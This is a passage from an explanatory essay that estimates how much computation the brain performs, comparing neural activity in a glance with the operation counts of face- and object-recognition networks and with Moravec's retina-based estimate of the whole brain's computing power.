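Carlsmith considers Hodgkin-Huxley more detailed than necessary and uses it for his upper figure. Part of the evidence is that simpler models predict real spikes fairly well. In experiments on brain tissue in a dish, they predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. These tests are limited because the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, bypassing whatever the dendrites do. It is also hard to know how good a prediction has to be. Carlsmith notes that someone could predict a lot about a conversation from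 its volume and turn-taking without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

### Dendrites and the deep network

Dendrites are the main reason to think that simulating a neuron might take much more computing power than a simple model suggests. They can produce their own spikes, and one study of living rats found that these occurred five to ten times as often as spikes in the cell body. The simple model leaves these spikes out because it treats dendrites as wires that carry inputs to the cell body.

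Dario Amodei, a technical adviser on Carlsmith's project, suggested why modeling dendrites might still take little computation. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up takes about 1,000 FLOP, and a final non-linear operation, which determines whether the sum is high enough, takes perhaps 10 more. If ten branches each perform their own non-linear operation on 100 of the inputs before passing the result on, the total rises only from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron can't have more of these operations than it has inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

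This argument is strongest if the model processes every input at every step, and weaker if it processes only the spikes that arrive. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, has on average one synaptic event per millisecond. Recalculating 100 branches in that millisecond, at 10 FLOP each, would take 1,000 FLOP, compared with 1 FLOP for the event itself. Carlsmith accepts that dendrites could increase his estimate a hundredfold or a thousandfold in this way, unless a program can avoid recalculating the branches so often.

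Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) measured a neuron's complexity by training artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one pyramidal neuron. Each network received the same incoming spikes as the model and had to predict the model's voltage and outgoing spikes, millisecond by millisecond. Doing this accurately took seven layers with 128 channels each, or about 10^7 FLOP per millisecond. When the researchers removed the model's NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the voltage around them, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough, which suggests that most of the difficulty came from those receptors.

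Scaling the larger network up to 10^11 neurons gives an estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as real but weak evidence for high figures. The researchers thought a smaller network might work, since they had not searched exhaustively. They also required the network to match the voltage as well as the spikes, although other neurons mostly receive only the spikes. The amount of computation needed to predict something also doesn't measure what that thing can compute, since forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer even though a hurricane can't be used as one.

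Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would get around the last objection by teaching a single living neuron a task that a network of that size can do, such as telling handwritten digits apart. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a great deal of computing. Paul Christiano, another adviser, was very sceptical that a neuron could do this.

### What a glance can leave out

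An estimate of the computing power needed for everything the brain can do has to include learning, for which Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per synaptic event. Very little of that belongs in an estimate for 150 ms. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines (small bumps that receive many of a neuron's inputs) disappear and form over two weeks. A neuron needs minutes to switch on genes in response to activity, and many of the chemical reactions that adjust synapses take seconds. But some synapses strengthen or weaken within a fraction of a second, so short-term changes could still play a part in a glance.

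Most of the brain's other signals are also too slow or too rare to add much. A nerve ending may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of neuropeptides, larger signalling molecules that spread between cells. Astrocytes, the non-neuronal cells most likely to take part in computing, begin to respond about 120 ms after the neurons do.

The direct electrical junctions between some neurons are an exception because they pass signals in less than a millisecond. One expert suggested that a model should update them at every time step, which would mean 1,000 updates a second for each junction, compared with about one for each ordinary synapse. The junctions would then account for most of the computation unless they were about a thousand times rarer than synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists seem to regard their role as minor.

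### Totals for the whole brain

Synaptic events, firing and learning each come to roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s at most, and Carlsmith gives the same range for the whole brain. The three ranges are not independent, because he began with one FLOP per synaptic event and then checked that a hundred times as much would cover most of the complications. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software, and sees a less than 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21.

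Some recent estimates are higher. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, propose that the brain stores information in repeating patterns of spikes within small groups of neurons. In the first of two calculations of the brain's computing power, they multiply 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second and by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike, roughly one FLOP for each synapse on the neuron, to get 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

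Ma and Guo's estimate differs from Carlsmith's mostly because they assume that every neuron in the brain fires simultaneously at the fastest rate its recovery time after each spike would allow. Lennie estimated that even 13 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole body uses. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, Ma and Guo's formula gives about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, which is in the lower half of Carlsmith's range.

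Ma and Guo's second calculation starts from an estimate that the brain can store 7.48 × 10^18 bytes and processes all of it every 50 ms. They count one FLOP for every three 64-bit numbers, two inputs and one output, and get 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The storage estimate depends on the assumption that the brain can distinguish moments separated by the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, which is the shortest interval that has a clear meaning in current physics. But noise in a neuron's membrane can shift the timing of its spikes by milliseconds. Ma and Guo say that the true limit for neurons is unknown, so their FLOP/s figure is better read as a consequence of that assumption than as a measurement of the brain.

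### Why the task may need less

Even an exact count of the brain's activity could overstate the computation that recognition requires, partly because the brain often uses many neurons to represent one quantity. Single neurons are unreliable, and using many of them averages out their errors. In local networks of thousands of neurons, about ten variables can often describe the activity. A computer's parts are far more reliable, so a program might store each of those variables once. Carlsmith thinks this could make the true requirement much smaller, and he would have investigated it first if he had had more time.

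The visual cortex also repeats similar detectors across the field of view. A neuron that detects edges in one patch can't detect them in another, so the brain needs separate detectors for each patch, with their own synapses. A program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere. Suppose the detector has 100 weights and the picture has 50,000 positions. The program stores and learns only 100 numbers, while separate detectors would need 5 million. But it still performs 5 million multiplications on each picture, because it applies the detector at every position. This repetition therefore makes the brain a poor guide to how much memory and training a machine needs, but matters much less for estimates of the compute needed to run it.

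The largest overstatement could come from emulation overhead, the extra cost of imitating a device part by part. Carlsmith shows how large it can be by applying the mechanistic method to a computer chip. The V100, a graphics chip used for AI, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle:

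2 × 10^10 transistors × 10^9 cycles per second = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The chip can actually perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

The 6502, a processor from the 1970s, is a second example. The original ran at about 1 megahertz. Programmers simulated it transistor by transistor on a computer that ran at about 1 gigahertz, but the simulated chip ran at only about 1 kilohertz, a thousand times slower than the original. Each simulated clock cycle therefore took about a million of the computer's own cycles.

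Neuroscientists could not easily tell if they were making the same mistake with the brain. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) used the standard methods of neuroscience to study a simulated 6502 chip. They could observe and change any part of it, but the methods still did not give them a meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

We can't simply divide the brain estimates by 200,000, because a synapse may do more useful work per event than a transistor does per cycle, which would make the overhead smaller. Byrnes guesses that a program built on the brain's operating principles would need about a hundred times less computation than one that simulates its neurons, and says he offers no justification for the number. The brain estimates could also be too low, if the brain does important computing at a level below the one being counted.

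A few small nervous systems are understood well enough to show what such savings might look like. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from an approaching object. Researchers think the electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body carries out a short calculation with logarithms, addition and multiplication. A program could do this calculation in a few operations, while a Hodgkin-Huxley model of the neuron would use 1,200 FLOP every millisecond.

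Another example is a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces rhythms in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit and found that very different settings could produce much the same rhythm. Copying the rhythm therefore doesn't require copying every detail. Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, warned Carlsmith that some of the details help the circuit change smoothly from one rhythm to another, something most models fail to reproduce.

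### Whether evolution wasted anything

Some biologists would expect fewer savings, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find uses for everything neurons can do. De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity rather than by simplifying. Cells can also be very efficient. When they build proteins, they use only about ten times the minimum energy that physics allows for the operations involved, which makes them several orders of magnitude more efficient than the best supercomputers. If neurons compute that efficiently, a chemical detail that looks unimportant may be necessary. Owls, for example, can detect differences of less than 10 microseconds in when a sound reaches each ear, although a spike lasts about a millisecond.

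Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted drew the opposite conclusion from evolution. The earliest neurons probably did something simple, such as turning a stimulus into a movement. Human neurons don't look very different from those of much simpler animals, so evolution may have made people clever mainly by connecting more neurons in better ways.

Both arguments are about how efficiently the brain uses its parts, and a machine has different parts. A brain has to be made of living cells, which send slow and noisy signals. It also has to grow from a small genome, fit inside a skull and run on the energy from food, and evolution could never start over with a new design. A brain could be nearly optimal under those conditions and still do work that a computer would not have to do. Carlsmith finds the reasons to expect a lower requirement more convincing than those to expect a higher one.

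### The limit from energy and heat

Physics sets an upper limit on some of this. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature. At body temperature, the minimum is:

k × T × ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature in kelvin. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. (Anders Sandberg, whose estimate Carlsmith cites, used a smaller minimum energy and got about 1.6 × 10^22.) Over 150 ms, the visual cortex's 18% share would allow about 2 × 10^20 erasures. That is several million times the largest number of synaptic events calculated for one glance.

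Converting the limit into FLOP requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. Ma and Guo assume 128 bits, the size of two 64-bit numbers, which would limit the brain to about 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. With 8-bit numbers, the limit would be eight times higher.

Ma and Guo also use Landauer's principle to support their own total. They calculate that 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s would require at least 2.37 watts. The brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication, so they conclude that it is 79% efficient and that their figure is reasonable. But any lower figure would also fit within 3 watts, including all of Carlsmith's range. The 79% figure is calculated from their total, and it conflicts with a 1998 estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that synapses and neurons use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum.

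The limit applies to the number of bits the brain erases, which is not quite the same as the number of FLOP a computer would need to imitate it. A physical process can use very little energy and still take a lot of computation to simulate. Carlsmith therefore doesn't consider the argument conclusive, although he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computation than the limit allows. The limit also sets no minimum, since a 20-watt light bulb gives off as much heat as a brain without computing anything.

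## What it costs a machine to recognise a face or an object

We can also find out how much work recognition takes by building a machine that does it and counting its operations. For decades nobody could build one. In 1966 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to have students build a significant part of a visual system in one summer, but the problem was far too hard. In 1979 Moravec's robot, the Stanford Cart, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs, because it stopped after every metre or so and spent ten to fifteen minutes processing its camera images. A toddler crosses such a room without thinking about it, so it was natural to conclude that seeing takes an enormous amount of computation that we never notice.

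Older computers may have failed to recognise faces and objects because they were too slow, or because nobody knew how to program them to do it. Moravec emphasised speed, and Carlsmith quotes him as writing that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". Programs that recognise faces now exist, so we can work out how much computation they need and whether the older computers could have run them.

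### From a photograph to a list of numbers

Patrick Grother works on tests of face recognition software at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, breaks the process into steps:

1. Find the face in the picture.
2. Align it, so that the eyes and mouth sit in standard positions.
3. Convert the aligned face into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
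4. Compare this embedding with one from another photograph to get a similarity score.
5. Decide that the two photographs show the same person if the score is above a threshold, which the system's owner chooses.

The machine deals with the invariance problem when it computes the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the face. A neural network learns to produce similar lists for different photographs of one person and dissimilar lists for different people, whatever the lighting or angle.

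*FaceLiVTv2* (Setyawan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of such networks for mobile phones. One member, FaceLiVTv2-S, has 4.62 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It takes a 112 by 112 pixel image of an aligned face and returns 512 numbers. Its first layers slide filters of 3 by 3 pixels over the image. Later layers work on coarser grids, from 56 by 56 positions down to 4 by 4, while the number of features recorded at each position rises from 24 to 384. In the last two stages, every position also exchanges information with every other position.

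The paper gives the cost of one pass through the network as 179 million operations, which it labels "FLOPs" in one table and "MAdds" in another. The labels matter because many papers in this field count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. The design of the network settles the question. One part of each block in the third stage expands 192 features to 384 at each of 49 positions, then reduces them to 192 again:

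49 × 192 × 384 × 2 = 7.2 million multiplications

Each multiplication comes with an addition. Setyawan and colleagues give a figure of 7.23 million operations for this part, so they count each pair as one operation. If we count them separately, the network needs about 358 million operations, or 3.6 × 10^8 FLOP. An iPhone 15 Pro runs the network in 0.54 ms.

The network has about 70 layers that must run one after another, roughly twice the 36 steps that neurons taking 5 ms each could complete before a person's eyes move towards a familiar face. Electronic hardware is fast enough to handle the extra depth, which may be one reason the network needs so little width.

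### Comparing the face with those a person knows

To recognise a friend, the system also has to compare the new embedding with stored ones. Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018) estimated how many faces it would have to store to know as many as a person does in *How many faces do people know?*. They asked 25 students to spend an hour listing people they knew personally and another hour listing famous people whose faces they knew. The students were still adding names at the end, but more and more slowly. The researchers extended this trend to the point where no new names would be added, which gave an average of 944 faces per person.

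People can recognise many faces that they don't think of when making a list, so the researchers also showed the same participants two photographs each of 3,441 public figures. They counted a face as known only if the participant recognised both photographs. For every famous face that participants had listed, they recognised 4.62. Applying this ratio to everybody they had listed gave an average of 4,240 known faces, which the researchers rounded up to 5,000. The estimates for individual participants were all between 1,000 and 10,000.

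Comparing one embedding with 5,000 others takes:

5,000 × 512 = 2.56 million multiply-adds

This is 1.4% of the network's 179 million. Storing ten photographs of each person would raise it to 14%. Nearly all of this machine's arithmetic therefore goes into converting the face into a form it can look up. Hawkins and Blakeslee's memory account does not explain that step.

For very large collections, searching takes more computation than running the network. A simple search through 12 million embeddings of this length would take about 6 billion multiply-adds, 34 times as many as the network uses.

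### How accurate the small network is

FaceLiVTv2-S scores 95.99% on IJB-C, a public benchmark of faces in photographs and video frames from uncontrolled settings. The network judges whether two sets of images show the same person. Testers set the threshold for a match so that the network wrongly accepts one in every 10,000 pairs of different people. The score is the share of same-person pairs accepted at that threshold, so the network misses about 4%.

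The network is a good face recogniser, but it would be a poor substitute for a person looking for a friend in a station. A person who knows 5,000 faces makes 5,000 comparisons whenever a stranger walks past. At a rate of one false match in 10,000 comparisons, that produces half a false match per stranger on average. If the errors are independent, about 39% of strangers would look like somebody the system knows. A threshold that allows only one false match in a million reduces this to 0.5%, but the network then accepts only 80.22% of same-person pairs.

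Larger networks do better. The table shows results that Setyawan and colleagues list for several designs, assuming that a multiply-add counts as one operation in all of them.

| Network | Multiply-adds per face | FLOP per face | IJB-C score, at 1 false match in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV1-2 | 60 million | 1.2 × 10^8 | 93.45% |
| FaceLiVTv2-S | 179 million | 3.6 × 10^8 | 95.99% |
| FaceLiVTv2-L | 309 million | 6.2 × 10^8 | 96.59% |
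| ResNet50-ArcFace | 6.3 billion | 1.3 × 10^10 | 96.81% |
| TransFace-L | 25.4 billion | 5.1 × 10^10 | 97.85% |

TransFace-L does 142 times as much arithmetic as FaceLiVTv2-S, and this reduces the misses from 4.0% to about 2.2%.

Commercial systems can meet the stricter threshold, at least on better photographs. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE* reports that in a NIST test of more than 350 algorithms, one that ranked only 112th on border-crossing photographs missed 1.08% of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million. NIST tests these programs as black boxes, so we can't simply add them to the table.

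### Whether old computers could have run it

The Cray-1 of 1976, the fastest computer of its day, had a peak speed of 160 million FLOP/s and 8 megabytes of memory. FaceLiVTv2-S would have fitted in that memory at one byte per parameter, and the Cray running at peak speed would have produced an embedding in a little over two seconds. The mainframe behind the Stanford Cart ran at roughly a million instructions a second, so it would have needed at least six minutes, which is comparable to the time the Cart took to travel a metre.

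But nobody in 1976 could have found the right 4.62 million parameters. Setyawan and colleagues trained their network on about 17 million photographs of 360,232 people, and went through the whole collection 50 times. Learning from a photograph takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter:

17 million × 50 × 3 × 3.6 × 10^8 ≈ 9 × 10^17 FLOP

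This would have taken the Cray about 180 years, and nobody had such a collection of photographs. Hardware was therefore an obstacle, as Moravec thought, but mainly to finding the program, since running a small face recogniser slowly was nearly possible half a century ago.

Programs have also improved in ways that depend little on faster hardware. FaceLiVTv2-S does slightly better on IJB-C than a network the same group published a year earlier, with less than half the arithmetic. On TinyFace, a benchmark of very small and blurred faces, Setyawan and colleagues list two versions of a network called ResNet34, both requiring 8 billion operations. The ordinary version ranked the right person first 56.1% of the time. The other, trained to give a face the same embedding at different resolutions, did so 70.4% of the time.

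### The machine's cost beside the brain's activity

By the earlier estimate, the human visual cortex handles 3 × 10^11 to 3 × 10^13 synaptic events in a 150 ms glance, which is about 800 to 80,000 times the number of FLOP that FaceLiVTv2-S uses. The gap would be wider if imitating a synaptic event took more than one FLOP, and Carlsmith allows for up to 100.

Networks for general object recognition need more computation. Most are tested on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, where the standard task is to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. The next table gives rounded published figures. Those for the object networks probably count a multiply-add as one operation, so the true number of FLOP may be twice as high.

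| Network | What it does | FLOP per image | Synaptic events in a glance, per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLiVTv2-S | Embeds one cropped face | 3.6 × 10^8 | 800 to 80,000 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Names the main object | 10^9 | 300 to 30,000 |
| ResNet-152 | Names the main object | 10^10 | 30 to 3,000 |
| BiT-L | Names the main object | 10^11 | 3 to 300 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | Finds and names several objects | 3 × 10^11 | 1 to 100 |
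| CoAtNet-7 | Names the main object | 2.6 × 10^12 | 0.1 to 10 |

CoAtNet-7, which Google researchers published in 2021, does roughly as many operations on one picture as the visual cortex has synaptic events in a glance, or about ten times as many if the low estimate of neural activity is right.

A machine can match human accuracy at naming objects with 10^9 FLOP, and does not need 10^12, if accuracy is measured by how often the correct label is among five guesses. EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture and meets this standard for about 95% of ImageNet pictures. Carlsmith reports that a human annotator managed 94.9%, and people take much longer than a glance to assign these labels. CoAtNet-7 uses about 2,600 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2 and gets 91% of pictures right on its first guess, compared with about 80% for EfficientNet-B2.

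ImageNet is also an odd test of people. Many of its categories are breeds of dog, and someone who confuses two kinds of terrier may still see perfectly well. People can also recognise far more than ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 30,000, which its author considered generous. Adding categories need not take much more computation, because they can share the features that the earlier layers detect. If each new category means comparing the picture with another list of 1,000 numbers, going from 1,000 categories to 30,000 adds 29 million multiply-adds, about 3% of the number EfficientNet-B2 performs.

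### Contests between people and machines

These ratios mean little unless the machines do the same task as well as people. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, compared people and networks on pairs of face photographs. In one test, 73 people, including 27 forensic face examiners, who compare faces for a living, had 30 seconds to study each of 84 pairs and rate how sure they were that both photographs showed the same person. The researchers scored each participant by the probability that they would rate a random same-person pair higher than a random different-person pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

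A network from 2015 scored 0.947, higher than most of the people tested. In a second test, with 20 difficult pairs and 184 people, a network from 2017 scored 0.958, while the median person scored 0.815. Phillips and colleagues conclude that machines often perform at or near the top of the human range.

The 2015 network uses the VGG-16 design, which takes about 3 × 10^10 FLOP per face, or 6 × 10^10 for a pair. In 30 seconds, a person's visual cortex handles roughly 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 synaptic events. The network, though inefficient, beat most of the participants with about a thousandth to a hundred-thousandth as many operations.

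People still contributed something that the network lacked. When Phillips and colleagues averaged each person's ratings with the network's in the first test, the mean score rose to 0.962, and many people who were less accurate than the network improved the result. The choice of people also matters. In another difficult matching test, reported in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, students were right 82% of the time, forensic examiners 90%, and seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional ability, 97%.

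All these tests use strangers' faces, which people find hard to recognise. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a change of photograph easily disrupts our identification of an unfamiliar face, but not of someone we know. A forensic test therefore compares machines with people on a task that people do less well than recognising someone they know. A fairer comparison with recognising a friend at a glance would give the machine many earlier pictures of the friend and test whether it could recognise the friend from an odd angle.

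Grother tried something similar with his own face, though with only one stored picture. He added a portrait from 2004 to a gallery of 12 million other people, more than any person could search, and searched it with later and earlier photographs of himself. Leading algorithms ranked the portrait first even when the new photograph was in shadow, dated from 2021, or showed him turned 90 degrees from the camera. They still missed some photographs entirely, and one man's holiday and office pictures are not a representative sample.

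Large-scale results are consistent with this. According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people who were in the gallery. In SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026), the French company Idemia says it now leads most of NIST's search tests. Grother says very poor pictures, long gaps in time, children's faces and injuries still cause errors. Identical twins also remain a problem, as they do for people.

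People used to have a clearer advantage over neural networks at recognising objects in distorted pictures. Carlsmith describes a 2018 experiment in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people pictures of objects for 200 ms and gave the same pictures to neural networks. The networks were more than 5 percentage points better on ordinary pictures, but people generally did better on distorted ones. Networks also lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects that controls for the usual backgrounds and viewpoints. BiT-L later reached 80% on ObjectNet with five guesses per picture, using about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2.

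By 2021 people had lost much of their advantage over networks. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and people on 17 sets of altered pictures, and the best networks beat people on most of them. These networks had usually learned from far larger collections of pictures. They still made different mistakes from people, which matters more for copying human vision than for doing the task equally well.

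### A whole scene instead of a cropped face

The comparison with FaceLiVTv2-S is unfair because the network receives a single still face, already cropped and aligned, while the person at the station has to find the friend first. The cropped picture contains about 38,000 numbers. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so the eye sends the brain about 27 times as many signals at once. If the network's computation grew in proportion, it would reach 10^10 FLOP, which is still at least 30 times below the count for a glance.

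Finding the faces takes further computation. A crude method would run a network as large as FaceLiVTv2-S on 1,000 overlapping patches of the scene to check each for a face. This would take 3.6 × 10^11 FLOP, about the same as EfficientDet-D7 uses to find and name objects of many kinds. If the network found 50 faces, embedding them all would add only 2 × 10^10 FLOP. A moving picture might multiply the total by four or five, since a camera taking 30 frames a second records four or five frames in 150 ms, although a program could reuse much of its work between frames.

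So a machine that searches a whole scene wastefully may use as many operations as the low estimate for the visual cortex. This objection supports a large figure for finding a friend in a crowd with methods this crude, but not for recognising a face that already fills the view. The experiments on familiar faces were closer to the second task, because each picture showed one face in a known place.

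Poor image quality also makes recognition harder. A distant face may cover only a few dozen pixels. Grother shows that some algorithms give high similarity scores to different people when the picture is 32 by 24 pixels. On TinyFace, FaceLiVTv2-S ranks the right person first only 47.8% of the time. Its developers also haven't tested it on heavily covered faces, for which the brain appears to need several passes. The small amount of computing this network needs is therefore a figure for reasonably clear pictures.

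### What else the brain sees

When you glance at a friend, you can also see how far away they are, which way they are walking and whether they look pleased to see you. The neuroscientist Kate Storrs told Carlsmith that naming the main object in a picture is a tiny part of what the visual system can do. The visual system also has to represent the world as a three-dimensional space that a person can move through.

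Recordings from the visual cortex support this. In a study of 307 neurons in monkey V1, the picture explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of the neurons, and an average of 28% in that half. In mice, V1 activity also reflects the animal's own movements and where it thinks it is in a maze. Human V1 can fill in the missing parts of a moving pattern, which a simple image classifier cannot do.

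This is a good defence of the claim that the brain does a great deal in a glance. It also explains part of the gap, since much of the counted activity has nothing to do with identifying the face. But it weakens the argument from fast recognition, because if most of the activity serves other purposes, we can infer little from the speed of recognition about how much computation those purposes need.

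The ratio is sensitive to how much of the visual cortex's activity goes into the kind of recognition that these networks do. Carlsmith uses 1% as a middle guess and admits that such figures are largely made up. If the share is 1%, the glance includes 3 × 10^9 to 3 × 10^11 relevant events, about 8 to 800 times the FLOP that FaceLiVTv2-S uses. The brain may then be only modestly less efficient than a small network at recognising faces, and more efficient than BiT-L or CoAtNet-7 at naming objects.

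We don't know how much computation a machine would need to see everything a person sees in a glance. Several tasks could share the layers that detect edges and simple shapes, so the machine might need much less computation than separate networks for depth, motion, expression and identity would. But judging that a child is in danger, or that a house would be pleasant to live in, draws on knowledge from outside vision, and we can't estimate the computation such judgements need from the operation count of an image classifier.

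### The cost of learning

The remaining objection is that machines need little computation for recognition because they did the heavy computation during training. This is true of FaceLiVTv2-S, whose training took about as much computation as 2.5 billion recognitions. The ratio for ResNet-152 is similar.

More training can also make a network more accurate without increasing the computation needed to run it. Setyawan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *FaceLiVT*, trained one version of their earlier network for either 20 or 40 passes through the photographs. Each recognition took 160 million operations either way, but the longer training reduced the share of same-person pairs that the network missed on IJB-C from 17.5% to 7.3%.

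The objection is therefore right about the computation needed to produce a recogniser. It doesn't show that recognition itself takes a massive computation, because the person at the station also did their learning beforehand. The machine's training total looks small when compared fairly, with years of human visual experience. At the estimated rates, an adult's visual cortex takes between an hour and a half and six days to handle as many synaptic events as there were FLOP in the training of FaceLiVTv2-S. For ResNet-152, it takes between 15 hours and about two months.

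People learn to recognise faces from far fewer than 360,000 people, and without a labelled set of photographs of each. They also start with a visual system shaped by evolution, and FLOP counts for training a network include nothing comparable. But each person has to learn to see, while a company can train a network once and copy it to every phone it sells. Recognising 2,500 faces on each of a million phones would take as much computation in total as training FaceLiVTv2-S.

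## Scaling up from vision to the whole brain

A face recogniser does one of the many jobs that a brain does. If we knew what fraction of the brain that job takes up, we could divide the machine's cost by the fraction and get a figure for the whole brain. This is a functional estimate:

FLOP/s for the whole brain = FLOP/s of the machine ÷ the part's share of the brain

Carlsmith cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who starts from DeepSpeech2, a program that transcribes speech about as accurately as people do and needs about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with a speaker. Drexler supposes that the brain uses at least 0.1% of its capacity for the same job, so the whole brain would have a capacity of at most 10^12 FLOP/s. He also matches a translation program that needs 10^11 FLOP/s with 1% of the brain, which gives 10^13 for the whole brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 10^14 from a program that locates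 the sources of sounds.

Such an estimate depends on two assumptions, but doesn't require knowing what goes on inside a neuron. The first assumption is that the machine does everything the corresponding part of the brain does. The second is that the rest of the brain needs as much computation per neuron or per gram as that part, depending on how its share of the brain is measured. If both are true, the estimated computing power would be enough, although better programs might need less. If the machine does only some of the part's work, the estimate is too low, and it is hard to tell by how much.

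### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec developed the best-known estimate of this kind over about twenty years, as he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the early 1970s he was trying to make a computer judge distances from pairs of pictures, but it was far too slow. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec compared the number of switching operations in a brain with the number in computer circuits and got a rough figure of 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he made another estimate, starting from the retina.

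The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and biologists understand it better than almost any other part of the brain. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of neuron to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to one small patch of the view and, roughly speaking, signals an edge, where one part of the patch is brighter than another, or a movement, where the brightness changes over time.

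Programmers of robot vision had written code for the same two operations. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, puts the cost at about 100 computer instructions for each edge or movement, and assumes that the retina processes about ten images a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so:

10^6 output fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second for the retina

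10^9 × 10^5 = 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain

Moravec's total is in computer instructions per second, which are not quite the same as FLOP/s. Grace (2015) used a rule of thumb based on real computers to convert it to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The conversion changes the estimate by a factor of three, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Moravec checks the result by comparing the brain's memory with its speed. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and if each stores one byte, it has about one byte of memory for every calculation per second, the same ratio ordinary computers have had for decades. But he notes that computers have this ratio because it suits the pace at which people work, and that video processors have far less memory for their speed.

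The other check comes from chess. By Moravec's measure, chess machines reached the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, when they had about a thirtieth of a human brain's computing power. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower effectively to chess, so he takes this as support for the retina estimate. But that fraction is a guess, and if Kasparov's brain were a hundred times less efficient at chess, the same result would imply 10^16 calculations per second for the whole brain.

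### Volume or number of neurons

The multiplier of 100,000 was controversial from the start. Hanson (1998) complained in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections. Anders Sandberg, another commenter, objected to scaling by volume and preferred to count neurons. He argued that the retina's tissue has a different structure from the rest of the brain's and is under different constraints. For example, the retina has to fit inside the eye, and light has to pass through several layers of its cells to reach the ones that detect it.

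Moravec had scaled by neuron count himself in the 1980s and got 10^13. He switched to volume in the 1990s, which raised the estimate tenfold because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In reply to Sandberg, he argued that evolution can make more, smaller neurons from the same energy and materials. On this view, the number of neurons reflects how finely the tissue is divided, so the amount of tissue is a better guide to how much it computes.

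The measurements of the retina matter more than this disagreement. Moravec based his multiplier on a retina weight of 0.02 grams. Sarpeshkar puts the weight at 0.4 grams, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times heavier than the retina. Scaling by volume would then give 4 × 10^12, less than Moravec got by counting neurons.

The table gives Carlsmith's results for several multipliers. The last two columns are based on newer, much larger estimates for the retina.

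| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From 10^13 (Maheswaranathan and colleagues) | From 10^14 (Batty and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Volume or mass | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
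| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The choice of multiplier changes the result by up to a thousand, and the choice of starting figure by up to a hundred thousand.

### Networks that predict the retina's spikes

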